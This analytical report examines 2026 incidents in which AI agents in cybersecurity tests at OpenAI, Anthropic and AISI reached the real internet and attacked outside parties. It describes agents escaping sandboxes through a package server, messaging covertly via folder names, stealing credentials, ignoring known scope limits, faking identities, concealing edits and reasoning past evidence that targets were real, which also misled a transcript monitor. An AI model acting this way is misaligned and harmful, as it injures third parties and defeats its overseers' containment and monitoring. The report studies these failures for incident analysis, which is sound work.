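Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents over the following days, and the earliest run in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt server, which had been online for just under 47 hours. The repairs had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server had failed on 6 July.

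Later on 8 July the agents had a message board again. They no longer had the common login, but the server let them create folders without one, so they wrote their messages as folder names.

An episode on 9 July is more informative about containment. Two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It got out instead through the exception OpenAI had made for packages, by exploiting the package server. An ordinary network barrier had therefore blocked direct access even by a strong agent that controlled its own machine.

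### The intrusion of 10 to 13 July

Some agents with internet access guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next day the same agent uploaded a dataset built to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose its secrets. By that afternoon another agent was running commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of the company's machines. Altogether they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

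These steps depended heavily on the models' capabilities. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and combined them with stolen credentials. Coordination mattered as much, because when one agent discovered a technique, agents in separate test runs could reproduce it within hours. Other people's mistakes were also a factor at this stage. Users had left credentials in public, and the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without authentication and used it as a base.

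Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when nobody knew whose agents they were or which model they ran on. The disclosure already pointed to both AI capability and engineering failure. The company called the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", and said the agents got in through two weaknesses in its own handling of datasets. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company had since improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

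### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had resumed attacking its research network. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used it to regain administrator rights. Other agents used a recently published Linux flaw to take control of the machine the server ran on. In the talk that Willison quotes, OpenAI's staff also mentioned service accounts with more permissions than they needed.

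These last steps support an engineering explanation better than the earlier ones do. Routine security maintenance is supposed to deal with published flaws, leftover keys and excessive permissions. The agents still had to recognise and combine these weaknesses, but for these steps they did not have to discover anything unknown.

A monitoring alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July finally led to a shutdown. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a host machine. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach of its systems, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI thus learned, a week after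 the intrusion had ended, that its agents were responsible.

### What the restart shows

One of the two tests that can distinguish a model explanation from an engineering one is to run the strong model again after repairing the sandbox. The restart comes close to this test, but how close depends on what the repair changed.

| | Before 5 July | After 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Common login for agents | Yes | No |
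| June flaw in the package server | Open | Closed |
| Old messages on the server | Yes | No |
| Agents could use the server | Yes | Yes |
| Server could reach the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Agents reached the internet | From 26 May | From 8 July |
| Agents gained administrator rights | 26 June | 13 July |

On one reading, no single flaw was necessary for the attack, because the agents could find another route. After the server was repaired, they had no common login and no messages to learn from, but they still found new flaws and a new way to communicate. In the same way, closing an open port would not stop an agent that could also get out with a leaked password. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) similarly concluded that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

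On the other reading, OpenAI left the weak design in place. Both escapes went through the same server. After one flaw in it was closed, every agent could still use the server, and it could still reach the internet. Willison (2026) pointed out in late July that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in the product. The escaping agents may not have used all eight, since OpenAI's models found some of them during the later review. Even so, a server with that many undiscovered flaws was a poor barrier. OpenAI seems to have agreed, because it removed the server from the environment after 20 July.

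The restart does show that the June flaw was not decisive, but the design reading is stronger on whether the sandbox was leaky in July. A fair definition of a leak is a weakness that a competent reviewer would have found beforehand with the methods of the time. The new flaw may not meet that definition, since neither company knew of it. The server's access to the internet does, because agents had exploited it in May and an OpenAI team had seen one of them online. The methods of the time also included OpenAI's own models, whose ability to find unknown flaws the company was measuring. It could have had them search the package server for flaws before letting test agents use it.

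The model may still have mattered. A weaker model might have found neither the June flaw nor the July one, and then the same poor design would have done no harm. Testing the same model without the package server, and an older model with it, would help show how much the model and the design each contributed. OpenAI's emergency response ruled out the first test, because the company removed the server and stopped the model within days of each other.

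The restart is also an imperfect experiment because the agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the first route to the internet were open, a fact missing from both readings. Wiping the server removed the old messages but not anything the model had learned from using them. If training in a leaky environment made the model more likely to look for leaks, its propensity to do so in July was partly a result of the engineering in May and June. A two-by-two table that treats the strong model and the leaky sandbox as separate factors would then be misleading. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose over one of the training runs behind this model, which is consistent with this explanation. It did not report a comparison with a model trained in a sealed environment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

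### Lessons for security and for alignment

OpenAI divided its lessons into a part on security and a part on alignment. Each part contains a good deal of both engineering and model explanation.

The first lesson in the report's security part is that model capabilities have grown, so defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. The report then turns to defences, where its advice is fairly traditional. OpenAI wrote that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that basic measures such as isolating systems and granting as few permissions as possible remain vital. But attackers will now find any remaining gaps faster and more thoroughly, so OpenAI wants several independent controls behind every security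 goal.

The alignment part reports that the models tended to cheat, persist and work together through unapproved channels. But it attributes these tendencies largely to OpenAI's staff, who had set tasks that may have had no solution, run training that sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds, and tested the models without the safeguards that customers get.

Neither part deals with the missed warnings, which come up in the chronology, in one sentence of the introduction and in the plan for better incident response. OpenAI also described them differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it had responded to early warning signs and passed them on had contributed to the incident. OpenAI thus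 accepted some blame in the post and made a claim about cause, whereas its wording in the report acknowledged only that a better outcome was possible.

Journalists gave the warnings much more prominence. Axios and The Next Web both put them in their headlines, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The second headline overstates OpenAI's concession, which was that it could have responded earlier. Whether that would have prevented the breach depends on what the response was. Patching the server on 27 June and carrying on might have led to the same result.

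### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

In the alignment part of its report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that persisted over long periods, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. That description is hard to accept given OpenAI's own chronology.

Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents were not rare. Agents had met impossible tasks in training on 8 and 12 May, and OpenAI wrote that faults in its infrastructure, combined with the scale of training, make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained its agents to persist, and agents had been messaging each other since May.

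The combination of blocked tasks, persistent agents and shared notes was not rare either. It occurred in May, when agents got onto the internet. In late June persistent agents with a message board took over the package server, and in July it happened again. The unrelated workload of 26 May also suggests this, because agents there used exposed Hugging Face credentials too, apparently without any influence from the agents that attacked in July. OpenAI has reported no other break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

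Behaviour that is very rare in a single run can also become likely in an evaluation with many agents. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents does so is 86%. The other agents then only have to find the board.

The word "unexpected" is easier to defend. OpenAI evidently did not foresee the attack, or it would not have restarted the tests. But much of what made it possible was foreseeable. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry (2026) said in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led the organisation to expect that leading models would be capable of such an attack. OpenAI also had direct evidence of its agents' propensity to go beyond their limits, because its staff had seen them do so in May and again in June.

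OpenAI's list is also incomplete as a causal explanation. Its three items concern the tasks and the models, and it omits the package server and the missed warnings. Persistent agents with impossible tasks and a message board could not have reached Hugging Face without a way onto the internet. In Mackie's terms, OpenAI listed some members of a set of jointly sufficient conditions and left out others that were just as necessary.

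### What a developer's own postmortem can establish

A developer is best placed to establish what happened inside its systems because it holds the logs. Outsiders have confirmed several parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face recognised the stolen credentials and the server address, and JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws. Wijk and colleagues traced the same course of events from 8 to 13 July in the agents' transcripts and messages. The admission about 27 June is credible because OpenAI had nothing to gain by inventing a decision that makes it look careless.

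The confirmation is weakest for the period before the restart, when OpenAI missed the early warnings. OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigation covered, which started on 26 June and left out the events in May. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and they relied on OpenAI's word that the rebuild had erased the old message board. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

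OpenAI's successive accounts show that outsiders' understanding of an incident depends on what the developer chooses to include. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the shutdown of 5 July or anything earlier. The Black Hat talk in August went back to May and covered the outage, but Willison's timeline of the talk does not include the 27 June alert. That alert and the sighting in May appeared in the documents of 26 August.

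*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September about another warning, from two employees who had emailed executives months before the attack. They were worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI's technical report does not mention this exchange. The main facts about what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems have changed little since July, but what people at OpenAI knew came out gradually and mostly later.

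Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the August report also left out the instructions the agents received. These matter to the dispute because an agent that breaks into a company against its instructions is stronger evidence of misalignment than one that was told to use any means. Wijk and colleagues, who conducted the outside investigation, reported that the instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified flaw.

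Claims about what would have happened otherwise are harder for any postmortem to support. OpenAI wrote that the system it now uses to monitor models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the claim probably overstates what a monitor built in June would have caught. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and people who received one on 27 June let the run continue.

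According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent researchers should investigate serious incidents, or at least review the investigations, and should examine how an agent's motives arose from its training. The August investigation did not cover training, so OpenAI's account of how the model acquired its habits rests on the company's own analysis. That account is difficult to test directly because OpenAI deactivated the model and locked away its weights after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

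## Reports on incidents where internet access was left open or granted

OpenAI's agents had to get past a package server before they could attack anyone outside. Anthropic and AISI soon disclosed incidents in which the agents had no barrier to get past. The internet connection was open by mistake in Anthropic's tests and on purpose in AISI's. Skill at breaking out therefore explains very little in either case. The argument is about what the models did once online and how far their instructions excuse it.

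### An open connection that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. By 30 July it had reached two victims, neither of whom had noticed the intrusion.

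All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments Irregular had built. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online because of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic conceded that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

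The break-ins took only modest hacking skill. Claude exploited weak passwords and services that required no login, and it did not find or use any complex vulnerabilities. Its persistence was more unusual, since the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was trying to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success and then came across a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It attacked this company in four runs and eventually recognised in each that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

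Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one for the target to install. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for a phone number, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried credentials for payment processors, before it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for less than an hour, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

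Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned this concern away. It did not recognise the certificate authorities for the sites it was visiting, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that the systems were staged.

The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it noticed that a machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack.

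One model recognised a real target and carried on, one reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic thought this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The warning deserves more weight than the pattern because the models had different tasks and encountered different evidence, and two of them appear in only one run each. The differences in behaviour may therefore come from the circumstances rather than the models.

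### From operational failure to misalignment

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the false statement in the prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to believe that the real systems were simulated. This explanation fits what Mythos 5 and the research model wrote in their reasoning. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model knew its target was real, according to the same post.

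A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed what happened to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still held that the set-up had contributed, and under its new rules, testers' prompts should forbid internet access rather than just state that there is none.

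Little of the evidence for this change was public at the time. Anthropic called its findings preliminary and listed several questions it had not answered, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. It was largely giving more weight to facts it had already published, such as Opus 4.7's refusal to stop. The main new fact was AISI's report on 4 August that Mythos 5 had also acted against real people in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. AISI did not report that its agents had been told anything false about internet access, so Anthropic's excuse from July did not apply to that test.

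Fuller evidence came in September, when Anthropic withdrew the July judgement. It wrote that, with only Claude's own statements as a basis, "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed." It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The July search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts that included this run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

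### Rerunning the transcripts with different evidence

Anthropic's researchers edited what the model had seen at a chosen point in the incident transcripts, then let it continue from there with another Claude model supplying the responses. This is much closer to a but-for test than reading a model's explanation of its own behavior.

The first test checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. Separate copies of the model saw each piece of output from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the output that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The gap probably overstates the model's bias, because its prompt during the incident said there was no internet access, which gave it a fair reason for doubt, and the copies had not seen that prompt.

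Another comparison avoids this problem. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, although the prompt was the same and the model had by then seen more signs that the internet was real.

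The result that counts most against the July explanation comes from reruns in which the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed itself to the upload. The share of reruns in which the model noted that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a false belief in a simulation had been driving those actions, weakening the belief should have made them less common. However, when a line in the output stated flatly that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

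Anthropic also examined the model with interpretability tools, including one that describes a network's internal activity in words. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, this tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treated the result as at most weakly suggestive.

Different interventions stopped the other models. A business registration record showing that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7, which attacked or read from the site in 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission, and its reasoning almost never addressed where that permission came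 from.

The research model's stopping, which had given Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July, turned out to depend heavily on luck. When researchers reran the model from the moment it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later if it had a new chance of stopping at each step. But when the researchers gave it a permitted way to end a task that had become impossible, and ran it from the point where its target disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time.

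The fourth incident shows even more clearly why such an exit matters. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It identified the problem and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked somebody else's computer.

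| Model | How the task went wrong | What the model took the real target to be | What changed its behaviour in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | It cut off its own target and could not abort | A machine set up for the exercise | No reruns reported |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name | A real company that was part of the exercise | A notice that access was forbidden |
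| Mythos 5 | Its plan needed a package on the real PyPI | Part of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Another competitor's target | A permitted way to give up |

Anthropic's July verdict used one phrase for three of these incidents, which was too coarse. The engineering explanation is strong for Opus 4.6, which probably wouldn't have attacked anyone if its abort command had worked. The model explanation is much stronger for Mythos 5, because no broken target or failed command pushed it towards PyPI, and it continued despite evidence that should have stopped it. None of the four incidents would have happened without the open connection.

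A model's biased reasoning can also make the safeguards around it less effective. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning about being in a simulation misled the monitor too. With that reasoning removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half of them. A better monitor of the same kind would therefore have helped little in this case unless it ignored the model's own account.

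These results have limits. The reruns start partway through a transcript, so a model may continue bad behaviour because the transcript already contains it. AI graders also classified most of the outputs. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

### AISI's agents and a real software maintainer

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended the runs and isolated the machines.

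The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI had run seven models on them a total of 122 times. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Most of these actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve its code. It sent files and messages to others in the hope that they, or their AI coding assistants, would run what it had written. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing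 its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

In September, Anthropic said that no model in its own four incidents had coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. AISI had already reported both behaviours from the same model, Mythos 5. The agent in AISI's report did conceal its purpose, though from a stranger on GitHub rather than from the people running the test, which is a real difference.

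AISI said that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. The agents had also not been told to keep away from outsiders. AISI's technical report, as Out-Law quotes it, confirms that they had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as the models improved. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, and AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

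Outside accounts of the same incident focused on either AISI or the model. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", whereas Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) named the model in its headline.

### Propensity when there is nothing to escape from

An agent can attack an outsider only if it first reaches the outside. The chance of an attack is therefore the chance that the agent gets access multiplied by the chance that it attacks once it has access:

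P(attack) = P(access) × P(attack, given access)

At OpenAI, the first factor depended on the package server's flaws and the agents' ability to find them. AISI set this factor to 1 by granting internet access to every run, which leaves only the second factor, and that is mainly a matter of propensity. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so the incident provides almost no evidence about whether the models could.

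The same design allows a rough comparison of models with containment held fixed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 2% of the time.

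The agents were not fully independent, since some reused accounts that others had left behind. The faulty prompts may also have been unevenly spread among the models. Capability still matters, because an agent needs some skill to open accounts and disguise malicious code. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 similar simulated challenges. Some models that did not complete an attack had reasoned mainly that it would be wrong or out of scope, but others had mostly run into practical obstacles. A clean record can therefore mean that a model was either unwilling or unable to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of these simulations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, which at least matches their order in the real incident.

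### Why 1 in 23,500 and 1 in 12 do not compare

Anthropic's July figures come to 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's to 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. Taken at face value, these rates mean that AISI's agents misbehaved nearly 2,000 times as often, although the most active model in AISI's test was one of Anthropic's.

Most of that gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. All 122 of AISI's runs had open internet access. Anthropic counted runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, and did not say how many had a live connection. A run in a sealed environment adds to Anthropic's total even though the agent has no opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic's figure therefore combines both factors in the formula above, while AISI's is close to the second factor alone.

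The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded. AISI described the attempts as unsuccessful, so its total might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

AISI's 122 runs were also the ones in which it had already found a problem. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If those contained no further cases, the rate across everything it searched would be roughly 1 in 4,000. Anthropic's rate depends just as much on which transcripts are counted. Its later search found seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million, which is not evidence that Claude had become 3,000 times safer since July.

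A useful comparison would include only runs with a live connection, and would match the models, the tasks and the definition of an attack. Even matched figures would need a correction for the instructions, because Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were offline, and AISI does not report doing so.

### How Mythos 5 came to treat a person as part of the test

In its reasoning during the UK incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether it had good grounds for believing this and whether the belief explained the attack. When an agent's record of a long task no longer fits in its working memory, the agent writes itself a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Then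 they either let the model resume the task, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every sample with all 16. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have suspected that it was in an alignment test. The apparent mismatch between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

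Mythos 5 had poor grounds for believing it was in a simulation. The maintainer's project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. It was also more capable than the other Anthropic models in the comparison, so they concluded that a lack of ability was not the reason. Every invalid argument they saw favoured the conclusion that the situation was simulated. They took this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

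The one-sided errors could also have a simpler explanation that involves no motive. Many training environments are simulations, as Anthropic noted in September, and a model trained in them may assume that anything unfamiliar is also a simulation. But that would not explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking in conditions where it answered that the maintainer was real.

The agreement between AISI and Anthropic on motivated reasoning is some evidence, but weaker than two independent findings would be, because the two groups worked closely, shared their findings, and both relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues also cited incidents involving models from Meta and Google as signs that the problem extends beyond one developer. Anthropic published its own assessment of the UK incident on 23 October, the same day as theirs, and called the use of fake identities "a severe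 form of dishonesty", a phrase Bot Mutiny quoted. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had attributed the same model's attack through PyPI to a badly set up test.

The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about how well a warning works. In Anthropic's reruns, a single flat statement kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package. In AISI's, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples even after the researchers had added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its summary. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI's warning was in a summary that moved further back in the context with every step. Anthropic found the same effect when it reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if three more turns had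 passed.

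## Outside investigators' reading of the agents' transcripts

Anthropic and AISI could rerun their incidents with altered evidence and see what the models did. Nobody can do this for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI has locked away the model that led it. The best remaining evidence of that model's propensity is what its agents wrote at the time, including their chains of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before and between its actions). Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, read these transcripts at OpenAI's offices and published the main outside account of them.

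### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days on site. They spent six days there over three visits because the first sets of data were too incomplete for firm conclusions. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

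To find out how much was missing, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages from the agents' message board to the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had posted them, and nearly all the others to a particular agent. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

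The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts that included the original reasoning, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also checked excerpts by hand and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

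### How 700 agents joined the attack

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's experimental model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, at most 6% found the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack, so an agent picked at random was unlikely to reach the board or attack anyone. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

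The 90% figure doesn't describe the model in general. Agents usually found the board after getting an impossible task and looking for a way to cheat, so those on the board were already inclined to break the rules. Some also took part only briefly.

After joining the board, agents assigned work to one another. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the result. "We should obey collective," one of them reasoned. An agent's interest in its own score does not fully explain this, but many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they often expected to lose little.

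The agents' influence on one another is hard to attribute to either the model or its surroundings. An isolated agent would have received no assignments, so the failure to keep agents apart was part of the cause. But the agents' readiness to follow requests from strangers was a tendency of the model. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this readiness, but the investigators could not pursue this under their agreement.

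### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

An agent might attack an outside company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, or it might attack knowing otherwise. The action logs could be identical, but investigators can tell the two cases apart by reading the agent's written reasoning. The difference matters for attribution because a misunderstanding may be the fault of unclear instructions, and better ones might prevent a repeat. Clearer instructions would probably have helped much less if the agent understood its limits and attacked anyway.

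Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended. The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

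Anthropic's Mythos 5, by contrast, had reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the real internet was a simulation. The agents at OpenAI mostly had no such misunderstanding, which weakens one engineering explanation, that they were confused about what they were allowed to do. It does not weaken the explanation that their tasks were impossible, which the agents themselves gave as a reason for carrying on.

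The investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for evidence that agents knew the attack was out of scope. These transcripts came from the earlier set that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. The investigators can therefore show that some agents in the attack knew, but not what percentage did.

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that objected had itself found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. These agents could evidently recognise ethical limits but applied them selectively.

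Almost none of the agents considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that did, and none of them went on to tell anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. A reporting channel might have helped, though the agents that mentioned having no channel did not look for one.

### Learning how the scorer worked, or stealing answers

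Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's account suggests instead that they were stealing answers, since it says they guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test.

The strongest evidence for this is that the agents already knew how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks, having worked it out within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, so they did not just submit the flags. They hoped that Hugging Face would hold records of other test runs with clues about that scorer.

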